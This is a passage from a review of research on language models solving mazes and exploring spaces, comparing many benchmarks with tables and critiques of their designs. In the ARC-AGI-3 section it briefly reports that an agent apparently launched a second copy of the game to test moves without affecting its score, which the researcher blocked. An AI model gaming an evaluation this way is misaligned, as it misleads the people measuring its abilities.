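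These correlations compare averages for the 11 formats, so the format may have caused both the strategy and the score. A list of neighbours, for example, is easy to read correctly and is also what a search procedure needs. Scores were far higher for two formats that describe the maze cell by cell in text than for the drawings, although procedure words appeared in fewer than 20% of the attempts in the versions of those formats where walls had their own cells. A model can evidently do quite well without writing in the style of a textbook algorithm.

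When the maze is given as an image, Rodríguez Salgado reports that the model first writes it out as rows and columns, then looks for a route in that text. In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 tried a path, hit a wall, tried several others, compared their lengths and chose one with 11 moves. Rodríguez Salgado likens this to breadth-first search, but it is closer to trial and error, because breadth-first search doesn't need to compare finished routes. The model was also searching the wrong maze, because it had copied an 8×8 maze as 10×10.

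Rodríguez Salgado then told models to trace the path visually, without writing out a grid or searching step by step. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote out the rows anyway. GPT-5.4 solved 17 of 20 mazes with this instruction and 19 of 20 with the normal one.

The visible reasoning comes mainly from Claude models, which had the lower scores. For GPT-5.5, which solved 96% of the mazes from pictures, the argument depends largely on how its score changed with the reasoning setting: 15% with no reasoning, 92% with low effort and 96% with medium effort. This shows that the model needs intermediate work to solve mazes, but not what form that work takes. Without reasoning, it solved all eight mazes that had few or no walls, but only 2 of the 15 where walls filled a quarter of the cells. It could therefore find the start and the goal in a picture, but usually failed when it had to plan a way around walls.

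Longer output improves accuracy only up to a point. *Spatial Competence Benchmark* (Vira and Harris, 2026) varied the maximum number of tokens, or pieces of words, that a model could produce, including its reasoning. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 4% with 1,024 tokens to 76% with 32,768, then slipped to 73% with 65,536. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 12% to 55% over nearly the same range and did not improve with a higher limit, though the model wrote more. The 75 problems in this experiment concerned geometry and the connections between regions, so the exact limits do not carry over to mazes. On the benchmark's separate three-dimensional maze task, which has only six mazes, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0%, GPT-5.2 17% and Gemini 3 Pro 50%.

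GPT-5.5 solved 4 of 10 *MazeBench* mazes of 20×20 cells with a limit of 8,192 tokens, but this score is a poor measure of the largest maze it can solve. It ran out of tokens on two mazes, so the limit may have hidden what it could do. Three of the four mazes it solved had no route, and the correct answer was to say so. It solved one of the seven that had a route. On three of the other six, it gave the right length for the shortest route but a path that the scorer rejected. Some of those paths may have been correct, because the scorer stored at most 50 shortest routes per maze, and even an empty 5×5 grid has 70 between opposite corners.

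### From 2024 to late 2026

Models were much weaker at solving fully visible mazes in 2024. The SPACE benchmark by Ramakrishnan and colleagues includes such a task. The model chose one move at a time, had up to 250 actions, and had to give a stop command on reaching the goal. GPT-4o did best, scoring 21.5% when mazes were shown as character grids and 10.4% when they were shown as images, while random moves scored 0%.

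Models of that generation also failed quickly as mazes grew. In *Lost in Aggregation* (Jiang, Luo and Meng, 2026), GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.3-70B solved almost none of the loop-free mazes of 10×10 cells or more when asked for the complete route at once. But they correctly answered between 30% and 75% of separate questions about much larger mazes, such as which way is open from a given cell or which branch leads to the goal. In the failed routes, 59% of first errors were wrong choices at junctions, 39% were misreadings of which neighbouring cells were open, and only 1% involved the general direction of the goal.

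Jiang and colleagues attribute the collapse to the difficulty of combining separate skills over a long plan, but compounding errors could account for much of it. A model that chooses correctly at 75% of junctions will get ten in a row right only about 6% of the time (0.75¹⁰). When a program walked the corridors and consulted GPT-4o only at junctions, the success rate rose by as much as 92 percentage points on medium-sized mazes, but it dropped again by the time mazes reached 30×30.

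The newest models score far higher. In *Lost in the Grid* (November 2026), Zhang, Tan and colleagues tested GPT-6.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash on 225 mazes, each presented both as a character grid and as an image. The boards measured 6×6, 8×8 or 10×10 including the outer wall, and the shortest routes took 2 to 17 moves. A model passed if it reached the exit within three times the length of the shortest route, so equally short alternatives and small detours also passed. Random moves passed 7.4% of the time.

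| Test | Model | From character grid | From image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramakrishnan and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10.0% | 2.2% |
| Ramakrishnan and colleagues | GPT-4o | 21.5% | 10.4% |
| Rodríguez Salgado | Claude Opus 4.7, low effort | 90% | 31% |
| Rodríguez Salgado | GPT-5.5, medium effort | not tested | 96% |
| Zhang and colleagues | GPT-6.1 | 82.2% | 89.3% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98.7% | 97.8% |

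The three tests differ in maze size and scoring, so GPT-6.1's 89.3% does not mean it is worse at mazes than GPT-5.5. Comparisons within a row are safer. Gemini 3.8 Flash did almost equally well from both formats, and GPT-6.1 did somewhat better from images. The large gap that Li and Zhu took as a sign of missing world models therefore depends on the model and the test. When the program showed an updated board after every few moves, GPT-6.1's scores rose to 96.4% from character grids and 99.6% from images, so some of its failures on complete routes may have come from losing track of its position.

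Small open models still solve fewer mazes from images than from text. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, which has about eight billion parameters, solved 48.9% of the mazes when they were given as character grids and 13.8% when they were given as images. Adding row and column numbers along the edges of the image raised the image score to 38.7%, which suggests that the model had trouble counting cells. Zhang and colleagues then trained only the parts of the model that process images, using 20,000 exercises in reading the contents and positions of cells on boards from the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. The score on maze images rose to 67.1%, although the training included no mazes and left the part that does the reasoning unchanged. Most of the model's earlier failures on images must therefore have come from misreading the picture.

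## Exploring a place that is only partly visible

When a maze test hides the walls, the model has to discover the layout before it can plan a route. It also chooses its own moves, so it may fail because it explored badly, lost track of what it had seen or planned poorly. What such a test measures depends on how much help the controlling program gives. Some report the model's position after every move, and some also keep the map.

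### A maze with rivers and pits

*AGI Maze as a Benchmark Framework for World-Modeling Agents* (Potapov, 2026) describes AGI Maze, a framework for text games released in July 2026. The player explores a grid, usually between 3×3 and 8×8 cells, without seeing its walls. The player is told only the rules, the grid's size and the starting cell. An unbreakable border, called the "monolith", surrounds the grid and has one opening. The player has to find a key, use it to open a treasure chest, and carry the treasure out through the opening. On each turn the player moves up, down, left or right, and the game replies with a short text. The number of steps is limited, and walking into a wall uses up a step without moving the player.

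In a maze with only walls, the player can always work out its position from its moves and the replies. Rivers and pits make its position uncertain. A river carries the player two cells downstream, or one cell if it is near the mouth, and the game does not reveal which way the water flows. A pit drops the player into another pit, following a fixed cycle that the player has to discover.

The following 3×3 example has two pits. Cells are again numbered (column, row) from the south-west corner, and the player starts at (1,1). To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that the key is equally likely to be in any cell except the start and the pits, that a player who enters the key's cell finds it, and that the game reports a fall but not where the player lands.

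| Turn | Move and reply | Where the player may be | Where the key may be |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | start | (1,1) | the other eight cells, 1/8 each |
| 1 | up: a wall blocks the way | (1,1) | no change |
| 2 | right: the player moves | (2,1) | the seven cells not yet entered, 1/7 each |
| 3 | up: the player falls into a pit | (3,1), (1,2), (3,2), (1,3), (2,3) or (3,3) | the same six cells, 1/6 each |
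| 4 | right: the monolith blocks the way | (3,1), (3,2) or (3,3) | those three, 2/15 each; (1,2), (1,3) and (2,3), 1/5 each |
| 5 | up: the monolith blocks the way | (3,3) | the five remaining cells, 1/5 each |

The player's last two moves ran into the border, once on its right and once above it. Only the top-right cell has the border on both of those sides, so the player must be there. It now knows that the pits are at (2,2) and (3,3), and that the opening is not in either section of border it hit.

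After turn 4, the cells in the right-hand column are less likely than the others to hold the key, because the player is standing in one of them and has found nothing. A player that tracked its own possible positions and the key's possible positions separately would miss this connection.

### Scores against a random walker

Potapov gave four small models the rules, along with a full record of their moves and the game's replies, and asked for one move at a time. The table shows how often they got out with the treasure. Each model made 100 attempts at each type of maze, ten on each of ten mazes. The step limit rose from 70 for the 3×3 mazes to 200 for the 5×4 ones.

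| Maze | Random moves | GPT-4o mini | GPT-5 mini | Gemini 3.1 Flash Light | MiniMax M2.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3, walls only | 24% | 11% | 65% | 79% | 28% |
| 4×4, walls only | 9% | 4% | 8% | 39% | 17% |
| 3×3 with rivers | 22% | 2% | 53% | 51% | 8% |
| 3×3 with pits | 25% | 23% | 36% | 42% | 34% |
| 4×3 with both | 21% | 10% | 25% | 27% | 9% |
| 5×4 with both | 3% | 0% | 3% | 1% | 0% |

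The random walker does about equally well on all three types of 3×3 maze, so rivers and pits do not make these mazes much harder to escape by chance. Gemini's score, however, falls from 79% in the simple mazes to 51% with rivers and 42% with pits. The hazards must therefore disrupt something that Gemini did and the random walker did not. The obvious candidate is tracking its position, which suggests that Gemini kept some track of where it was in the simple mazes.

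On the 5×4 mazes with both hazards, Gemini's 1% and the random walker's 3% are too close to rank with 100 attempts, and no model did better than random moves. GPT-4o mini did worse than random on most types of maze. This can happen when a model keeps repeating moves that don't work, because a random walker eventually breaks out of any loop.

Potapov also counted successes within half the step limit, which he considers a reasonable limit for people. By this measure, Gemini scored 43% on the simple 3×3 mazes and the random walker scored 4.5%. Potapov says people do much better, but he reports no measured human scores. Guimaraes (2025) did compare them on a different maze task, and found that people and mice both outperformed an agent based on a language model.

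All these results come from AGI Maze's training mazes, the easiest group that counts towards a score. Other groups add new equipment, such as a boat or a flashlight that reveals a neighbouring cell, and one group remains private so that developers can't tune their agents to it.

### Notes as an external map

Stronger models did better on the 5×4 mazes with both hazards. In a few runs with the 200-step limit, GPT-5.5 succeeded about 30% of the time and Gemini 3.5 Flash about 40%. Potapov then had the models write notes before choosing each move, covering what they had explored and what they planned to do, and kept the notes in the history. With these notes, GPT-5.5 rose to 60% and Gemini 3.5 Flash to 70%, while the four smaller models scored zero.

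The notes typically recorded the player's coordinates, the chest's location once the player had found it, and which cells remained, but rarely a whole map. All of this information followed from the history the models already had, so Potapov concludes that they were not constructing it internally when they chose moves without notes.

The result supports a weaker conclusion. If a model already had an accurate internal map and could use it freely, writing down its position should add little. But writing notes also gives the model more computation before each move, some of which may go into planning, and means it doesn't have to work out its position again on every turn. A model might represent its position internally on every turn and still lack the computation to plan well from it.

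There were also few runs. Potapov does not give the number, but if each percentage comes from ten runs, GPT-5.5 went from three successes to six. Even if notes had no effect, a rise at least that large would occur by chance about 18% of the time. Gemini 3.5 Flash improved by a similar amount, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but the size of the benefit remains uncertain. Researchers can investigate more directly whether a model builds an internal map by examining its internal activity, and there are now prediction datasets based on AGI Maze for this.

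A program can also keep the map for the model. Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents*, wrote programs that track what an agent has seen and where unseen objects could still be. The agent could query the program at any time. In BabyAI, a grid world where the agent sees only the cells in its field of view, it could also ask for a map. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed more BabyAI tasks with this help and needed fewer steps. A different aid, which only warned it about invalid moves, made little difference. Sonnet was apparently better at planning than at keeping track of the grid.

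Kumar and colleagues then tested whether a plain record of past observations would have been enough. They used two other text games, one about household chores and one about science experiments, with the smaller models Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B. The record helped in some cases, but the models did consistently better when the program also listed where an unseen object might be. However, the researchers had built in the games' rules for placing objects, so the list included information that the agent's own observations didn't provide. In one chore, Sonnet ran out of steps searching the fridge, shelves and drawers for an egg. With the list, it found the egg in the garbage can, which the program had named as a possible place from the start. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the benefit came from tracking uncertainty and how much from knowing extra facts about the game.

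### When the game supplies the position

*MazeEval* (Einarsson, 2025) removes uncertainty about position by giving the model its coordinates at every step. The model also receives the goal's coordinates, the distance to the nearest wall in each direction, and a list of every position it has visited, with the wall distances it saw there. Einarsson tested eight models on loop-free mazes from 5×5 to 15×15 cells, with five mazes of each size. A model failed if it visited a cell ten times or used more than 3n² moves in an n×n maze.

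OpenAI's o3 solved every maze up to 15×15. No other model solved a maze larger than 12×12, and Claude Sonnet 4 solved at least one of the five mazes at that size. The largest mazes that Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved were 11×11, and the largest that GPT-4o solved was 8×8. Einarsson also reports that o3 solved a 30×30 maze and failed a 40×40 one, but he tried only one maze of each size, in English and in Icelandic.

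Every failure came from visiting the same cell too often. Einarsson concludes that the models could not combine what they had seen into a spatial memory, although they had a perfect record of their path. The loops do show that the models made poor use of the record, but avoiding them takes much less than a map. Anyone who keeps one hand on the wall will get through a loop-free maze, passing each opening at most once in each direction. An n×n maze of this kind has n² − 1 openings, so the walk takes at most

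2(n² − 1) moves,

which is below the limit of 3n². It also enters each cell at most four times, once through each side. A simple rule that needs only the last move and the nearby walls would therefore have solved every maze in the test. The failures reveal a lack of systematic search, and o3's perfect score doesn't establish that it had a map.

The efficiency of o3's routes is more striking. The shortest route was on average 89% to 100% as long as the one o3 took, depending on the maze size. A good map of the explored cells can't fully explain this, because it doesn't show which unexplored branch leads to the goal. The long sight lines may have revealed many dead ends early, or these mazes may have had few tempting wrong turns.

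Einarsson ran the same mazes in Icelandic. The largest size solved fell from 12 to 8 for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 11 to 8 for Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but stayed the same for o3, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. He takes the overall drop as a sign that the models' spatial reasoning depends on patterns in language. A map made of coordinates should work equally well in either language. But a model that understands Icelandic instructions less well, or reasons less carefully in Icelandic, would also do worse, even if it represented space in the same way.

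### When the game also keeps the map

In *LLMs for Text-Based Exploration and Navigation under Partial Observability* (April 2026), Sandfuchs, Melchert and Frochte gave nine models still more help by having a program keep the map for them. A simulated robot moved around a 19×21 character grid and saw the 5×5 area centred on itself. At every step, the program added the new view to the map and showed the model the result, with question marks for unseen cells. The model could not run code. It had 400 steps either to reveal the whole grid or to reach a goal whose location it was given.

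The three layouts were an easy one with a single barrier, a medium one with an S-shaped channel and dead-end bays, and a hard one that was a maze with several branches. The table gives results for runs without worked examples. The first figure in each cell is the average share of the grid revealed in the exploration task, and the second is how often the model reached the goal in the navigation task, with the average number of steps in brackets. The shortest routes took 24 to 26 steps.

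| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random moves | 54%; 8% (282) | 46%; 3% (316) | 36%; 8% (283) |
| GPT-5 | 100%; 100% (26) | 100%; 100% (48) | 89%; 100% (32) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100%; 100% (29) | 99.5%; 100% (52) | 59%; 100% (43) |
| GPT-5-mini | 99%; 100% (60) | 99%; 0% | 63%; 100% (56) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 35%; 100% (60) | 16%; 0% | 16%; 0% |

GPT-5-mini revealed nearly all of the medium layout when told to explore, but it never reached the goal there in 13 attempts. The program kept the map in both tasks, so memory for the layout can't explain the difference. The model probably kept heading for the goal and getting stuck in the bays.

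Many of the weaker models revealed less of the grid than random moves did. They favoured "up" and "right", ended in an upper right-hand corner and repeated the same few moves, sometimes more than 100 times. The design of the test may have made this worse, because the model saw only the current map and the one before it, and the map did not mark where the robot had been. Once a robot is circling through cells it has already revealed, almost nothing in the input changes from one lap to the next, which gives the model little basis for choosing a different move. Sandfuchs and colleagues chose the short history because they had found that longer ones also caused confusion and looping.

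GPT-5 took 48 steps on the medium layout, where the shortest route is about 25. Only someone who knew the whole layout in advance could be sure of taking that route, and an explorer without that knowledge will sometimes enter a dead end before seeing that it is one. Comparing GPT-5 with a standard robotics program that replans its route after each new view would have shown how much of the detour was avoidable, but the researchers left such programs out to study text-only control.

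### Code as an external map

A model that can run code can write its own simulator and try out moves in it. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of abstract turn-based games from the ARC Prize Foundation, has become the main test of this approach. The player sees a 64×64 grid and gets no instructions, so it has to work out what its actions do and what the goal is. The score compares the player's action count on each completed level with a human baseline, so aimless experiments lower it. People can solve the games, but leading AI systems scored below 1% in March 2026.

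*Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) describes an agent that writes a Python simulator of each game while playing it. The agent guesses the rules from a few moves and puts them into code. A checking program then replays every recorded action in the simulator and compares the predicted grid with the actual one, cell by cell. The agent corrects any mismatch, simplifies the code and searches for a plan inside the simulator. When it carries out the plan in the real game, another program stops it as soon as a prediction fails.

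With GPT-5.5, the agent completed 15 of the 25 public games and scored 58%. With GPT-5.4, it completed 8 and scored 41%. Its typical weakness may have been settling too early on a wrong set of rules and then refining them. Performance also varied widely between runs, and GPT-5.4 scored 100% on one game where GPT-5.5 scored 58%.

In earlier trials, some agents found that the game itself was a better simulator than any they could write. At least one appears to have started a second copy of the game, where it could try moves without affecting its score. Rodionov blocked this and discarded those results.

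The simulator is a world model that anyone can read and test, unlike whatever the language model represents internally. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, July 2026) tested whether the simulator produces the score by comparing it with written notes. In the version with notes, the agent had to keep a description of the game in words. It could still run short scripts but did not have to maintain a simulator.

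| Model and reasoning effort | Notes | Simulator | Simulator, simplified and checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34% | 34% | 39% |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 41% | 45% | 54% |
| GPT-5.5, high | 59% | 51% | 66% |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 73% | 70% | 75% |

With GPT-5.5, a simulator alone was no better than notes. The full method, with simplification and checking, scored highest in every row, though by only two points in the last. Changing the model or giving it more time to reason often mattered more. Each score comes from a single run through the 25 games, so small differences between columns may be due to chance.

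Later in the same study, GPT-5.6 Sol completed every level of every public game with the full method, scoring about 99% and using fewer than half as many actions as the human baseline. At the highest reasoning effort, it also completed every level with notes alone, using 41% fewer actions than the baseline. The public games are close to solved, four months after scores were below 1%. But they are easier than the private games, on which Rodionov has not tested the agents. GPT-5.6 Sol also came out after the public games were published, so its training data may have included them. The agents never learned the benchmark's name, which makes any such exposure less likely to have helped.

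Potapov objects that ARC-AGI-3 barely tests how agents handle hidden places, because the player can see nearly the whole state of the game at every step. The hard part is discovering the rules, whereas in AGI Maze the player knows the rules and has to infer the layout. He expects agents that build maps or simulators to do much better at AGI Maze too, but he has not tested any.

### Searching real rooms

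ActSpace-Bench, described in *Seeking in Space* (Liu, Li and colleagues, November 2026), uses photographs of real homes and offices instead of grids. A model moves between camera positions in scans of 72 indoor scenes, with each step covering about 0.3 metres and each turn about 45 degrees. It first reads three to five questions, such as how far the cabinet is from the shelf or where the fireplace lies relative to the starting view. The starting view never shows everything needed to answer them, but the model can take up to 40 steps to look around before it answers them all.

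A low score could mean that the model failed to find the right objects or that it misjudged what it saw. To tell these apart, Liu and colleagues had each model answer the same questions from photographs taken along two other routes. One was a random walk of 40 steps, and the other was the ideal route, the shortest path that shows all the objects in question. *Theory of Space* uses scripted explorers, fixed programs that gather observations, for a similar purpose.

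A model exploring on its own keeps the starting photograph and only the eight most recent others, but on the two reference routes it gets every photograph at once. This difference complicates the comparison with the random walk, so Liu and colleagues repeated the random walk with the same limit of eight.

| Model | Own exploration | Random walk, all photographs | Random walk, last eight | Ideal route |
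|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 74.0 | 70.1 | 61.7 | 85.6 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 68.7 | 61.8 | 43.2 | 89.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 61.2 | 59.2 | 46.8 | 80.9 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 55.1 | 61.4 | 37.8 | 86.9 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 45.2 | 55.6 | 43.2 | 75.3 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 40.3 | 54.0 | 46.5 | 67.5 |

Scores are percentages, and random guessing gives 26.2. In the first comparison, Opus gains only about four points from choosing its own route, and Terra appears to search worse than a random walker. With equal memory, Opus scores 12 points higher than the random walk, Terra 17 and Sol about 25. These three models do search better than a random walker, and the eight-photograph limit had hidden most of the benefit. Haiku and Luna still gain little or nothing.

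The same caution applies to the ideal route. Sol scores 21 points higher on it than when it explores, and Liu and colleagues describe this gap as room for better exploration. Part of the gap must come from memory, though, because the ideal route also keeps every photograph in view. The study did not test an ideal route with only the last eight photographs, which would separate the two effects. Human annotators answered from photographs that already showed the relevant objects, so their score of 82.5 is not a benchmark for exploration.

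A model's memory of objects after their photograph disappears bears more directly on whether it builds an internal map. At the end of each episode, Liu and colleagues asked Terra and Haiku for the position of every object in the questions. Of the objects it had seen, Terra gave positions for 91% of those still in its photographs, with a typical error of 0.4 metres, but for only 15% of those whose photographs had disappeared, with a typical error of 1.4 metres. Haiku gave positions for 47% of the objects whose photographs had disappeared, but its typical error was 2.1 metres.

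The full written record of moves and positions stayed available throughout, but it showed only where the model had been, not what it had seen there. To keep a lasting map, a model had to estimate each object's position while the photograph was still visible and carry that estimate forward. Terra mostly did not do this. When the evidence for a question had disappeared, it usually declined to answer, and its average score fell from 0.78 to 0.26. Opus's average fell only from 0.87 to 0.83. Opus had evidently kept the relevant information in some form, but the researchers did not ask it for object positions, so it is unclear whether it kept a map.

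ActSpace-Bench does not test path integration, the ability to keep track of one's own movements, because the program gave the model its distance and direction from the start and the way it was facing after every step. The model still had to convert each view into the fixed frame of the starting position, and even strong models sometimes failed at that. In one episode, a cutting board lay behind the starting position and to the right. Terra was facing almost backwards when it last saw the board, on the left of the photograph, and it wrongly answered "back-left". GPT-4o had similarly confused its current frame with the starting frame on walks described in text.

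The headline score is also a poor measure of whether a model knows what it has not seen. In about 6% of the questions, the researchers had removed every photograph of the object, so the right answer is that the model cannot tell. Opus never gave that answer when it explored for itself. In 37% of its episodes it noted that it had not seen an object and then guessed anyway, which is sensible because the scoring rule gives no credit for declining an answerable question. Terra correctly declined 84% of the impossible questions but also left many answerable ones blank. Opus therefore scores higher, although Terra's answers are a better guide to what it believes about the space.

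TVRBench does not give models the position. In *Where to Look*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) showed models a target photograph taken somewhere in a simulated home. The model had to move and turn until its own view matched the target exactly, and then stop. The best of eight models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, succeeded 12% of the time, while people succeeded on 93% of a sample of the tasks. These models are older than the leading ones on ActSpace-Bench and the success rule is much stricter, so the low scores do not show how much the missing position matters. In a further experiment, the small model Qwen3.5-9B had much more trouble working out where to stand than which way to face. It succeeded 80.5% of the time when it only had to turn or tilt its view, and 10% when it only had to move to another spot.

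## Finding landmarks and shortcuts after a guided walk

On a guided walk, the tester chooses the route, so the model cannot fail by exploring badly. The model watches a recording of the walk, then either answers questions about the place or returns to the start and navigates on its own. Psychologists have long used such tasks to test people. SPACE, a benchmark that Ramakrishnan and colleagues at Apple first posted in October 2024, adapts five of these tasks for language and vision-language models.

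### What the five tasks require

SPACE has ten layouts, which draw on earlier experiments with animals, people and artificial agents. Each layout comes in three versions with different wall textures and landmarks. The landmarks are framed pictures of objects such as a guitar or a lawn mower.

| Task | What the model does after the walk | Knowledge it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | Imagines facing one landmark and picks the angle to another | Survey knowledge |
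| Distance | Picks the list of straight-line distances from one landmark to the others | Survey knowledge, or a network with rough distances |
| Sketch map | Picks the correct map of the landmarks | Survey knowledge |
| Retracing | Walks from the start to the goal along the route it saw | Route knowledge |
| Shortcut | Walks to the goal by a shorter way than the one it saw | At least a network of connected places |

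The first three tasks offer four options each, so guessing scores 25%. In the two walking tasks, the model chooses one move at a time, sees a new view after each, and must give a stop command when it reaches the goal. Random moves score 0%. A model could find a short route by luck or by looking around for the goal, so even the shortcut task does not strictly require a stored layout.

Even a rough idea of the layout is enough to beat chance on the direction questions. In one sample question from Ramakrishnan and colleagues, the options are −69°, −39°, 81° and 111°, with negative angles to the left. Someone who knew only that the landmark was on the right could get about half of such questions right by guessing between the two positive angles. A score near 25% therefore suggests that a model lacks even a rough sense of direction.

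The distance questions have a loophole. Their wrong options distort the ratios between distances, because models are poor at estimating metres. In all three printed samples, three of the four options contain the same five numbers in different orders, and the fourth stands out, in one case because it includes a negative distance. If these samples are typical, a model that ruled out the fourth option and guessed among the rest would score 33% without having watched the walk.

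### Three versions of the same walk

In the first-person version, the model sees what a forward-facing camera would record. The recordings run from 61 to 240 frames. The longest exceeded what the models could accept, so the researchers kept only every second frame. The model moves in steps of 0.25 metres and turns of 30 degrees.

The second version replaces the camera view with an overhead map. The map covers a 2.5 by 2.5 metre square, stays centred on the agent, and uses colours for walls, floor and landmarks. The model no longer has to interpret perspective, and it moves one cell up, down, left or right. The third version presents the same map as text.

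Neither map version shows the whole building at once, and the recording does not list the moves. The model has to work them out from the overlap between screens. Here are two successive screens like those in the text version, drawn with # for a wall, a dot for floor, * for the agent and K for a landmark:

```
first screen      second screen
# # # # #         # # # # #
# . . . .         . . . . #
# . * . .         . . * . #
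# . # # K         . # # K #
# . # # .         . # # . .
```

Everything has shifted one column to the left, so the agent must have moved one cell to the right. If it started at (0,0), it is now at (1,0). K was two cells right and one down from the start, so it is at (2,−1). K is now one cell right and one down from the agent, and (1,0) + (1,−1) gives (2,−1) again.

Suppose that the agent later reaches (1,4) and sees a landmark M two cells to its left, at (−1,4). The step from K to M is then

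(−1,4) − (2,−1) = (−3,5),

and the straight-line distance is √(9 + 25), or about 5.8 cells. K and M never appeared on the same screen. SnorkelSpatial never requires a model to join up views like this.

### Scoring a walk

SPACE scores both walking tasks by success weighted by path length, or SPL, which Anderson, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents*, proposed as a standard measure for navigation:

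SPL = (1/N) Σ Sᵢ × ℓᵢ / max(pᵢ, ℓᵢ)

N is the number of trials. For trial i, Sᵢ is 1 if the agent stopped at the goal and 0 otherwise, ℓᵢ is the length of the shortest route, and pᵢ is the length of the route the agent took. If the shortest route takes 10 steps and the agent reaches the goal in 14, the trial scores 10/14, or 0.71. An agent that walks past the goal without stopping scores 0, because it may not have recognised the place. If an agent fails this way in one trial, takes the shortest route in another and takes the 14-step route in a third, its average is 0.57.

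Agents that behave quite differently can get the same SPL score. An agent that always succeeds by routes twice as long as necessary scores 0.5, and so does one that takes the shortest route half the time and otherwise fails. *ObjectNav Revisited* (2020) adds that SPL varies a lot from one set of trials to another, cannot be compared between sets with very different route lengths, and does not penalise turning on the spot. In the first-person version of Apple's *SPACE benchmark*, a model can therefore spin around to look for the goal without lowering its score, though this uses up some of the 250 moves that the benchmark's code allows.

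SPL has a more serious problem in the shortcut task, where a model can score well above zero without finding a shortcut. If the recorded walk took 20 steps and the shortest route takes 10, a model that copies the walk exactly reaches the goal and scores 0.5. To tell whether models found shortcuts, readers would need to know how often their routes were shorter than the walk they had seen.

### GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet

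The scores below are from the paper's 2025 conference version. The walking scores are SPL multiplied by 100, and the others are percentages of correct answers.

| Version and participant | Direction | Distance | Sketch map | Retracing | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 25 | 25 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| First-person: people | 82.8 | 83.2 | 96.6 | not tested | not tested |
| First-person: GPT-4o | 32.0 | 36.5 | 33.3 | 6.6 | 6.4 |
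| First-person: Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 29.0 | 34.4 | 27.5 | 7.4 | 0.0 |
| Map image: people | 82.9 | 82.5 | 100 | not tested | not tested |
| Map image: GPT-4o | 29.5 | 31.9 | 33.3 | 23.6 | 25.9 |
| Map image: Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.5 | 40.0 | 30.0 | 15.4 | 13.7 |
| Map text: people | 66.7 | 76.5 | 66.7 | not tested | not tested |
| Map text: GPT-4o | 28.7 | 33.3 | 46.7 | 27.5 | 26.6 |
| Map text: Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 29.2 | 40.2 | 51.7 | 26.5 | 20.0 |

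Both models scored close to chance on directions in every version, and several of their distance scores were close to the 33% that the loophole would give. The best first-person shortcut score, GPT-4o's 6.4, is equivalent to a perfect route in one trial out of 16.

The overhead map roughly quadrupled GPT-4o's walking scores but did not improve its answers about direction and distance. The gain therefore probably came from easier walking rather than a better grasp of the layout, since the map version has no turns to manage and shows the goal as a labelled cell. GPT-4o also scored about the same on shortcuts as on retracing. A model that mostly replayed the recorded walk should do better on retracing, where an exact copy earns full marks. GPT-4o may instead have searched for the goal afresh each time, but the routes in the two tasks differ, so the comparison is rough.

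The clearest sign of layout knowledge is in the text version of the sketch-map task, where Claude scored 51.7% and people scored 66.7%. Claude scored only 29.2% on directions from the same kind of text. A model with an accurate layout could work out both answers, but one or two correct relations between landmarks may be enough to rule out some of the wrong sketches. Claude's results are consistent with having learned a few of these relations but not the whole layout.

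The prompts may also have limited the models' performance while walking. The models could reason step by step in the question tasks, but while walking they had to keep their reasoning to one or two short sentences per move, which left little room to work out coordinates in writing.

Ramakrishnan and colleagues conclude that the models fall short of the spatial intelligence of animals. They did not test animals themselves, but relied on published research on what animals can do, including Tolman's shortcuts, which later experiments have often failed to reproduce. The human scores come from 29 people who each watched a walk through one building and answered without pen and paper. The researchers did not test people on the two walking tasks, because that would have meant bringing them in to use the simulator. Anderson and colleagues had recommended measuring human performance in this way to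 establish what counts as a good SPL in a given environment. Without that measurement, we know that 26.6 is low, but not how far below human performance it is.

These scores are a poor guide to what current models would do, because performance on fully visible mazes improved so much between GPT-4o and GPT-6.1. There appear to be no published SPACE results for 2026 models. The newest OpenAI and Anthropic models listed in an April 2025 copy of Apple's code page are GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

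### Whether the models could read the input

To find out whether misread input caused the failures, Ramakrishnan and colleagues asked GPT-4o and the older GPT-4V simple questions about the same images and text. They did not include Claude in this test.

| What the questions covered | GPT-4o | GPT-4V |
|---|---|---|
| One overhead map image: its size, the agent's position, walls, floor and landmarks | 79.9% | 83.6% |
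| The same map as text | 90.9% | 94.2% |
| One first-person image: which landmark it shows, and where in the picture | 92.6% | 66.8% |
| Two successive first-person images: which move connects them | 59.3% | 48.0% |

Ramakrishnan and colleagues attribute the failures to a lack of spatial cognition rather than unreadable input, because these scores are much higher than those on the main tasks. This is fairly convincing for the text version, since GPT-4o could read a single screen well but still scored near chance on directions.

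For the first-person version, the last row of the table supports the opposite reading, because a model has to know how the camera moved between frames to build a layout from a video. If GPT-4o identifies each move correctly 59.3% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets ten in a row right about 0.5% of the time. The recordings are far longer than ten frames, and dropping every second frame makes the movement between frames larger. Landmarks that reappear could correct some of the errors, but a model that tracks its movements this poorly would struggle to place anything, even if it were excellent at building a map from accurate information. The conclusion still holds if perceiving movement counts as part of spatial cognition, but it is then no longer about maps.

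The researchers did no matching check for the map versions. They tested whether GPT-4o could read one screen, but not whether it could tell from two successive screens which way the agent had moved. Every other step in the K and M example depends on that ability.

### Walking a route backwards

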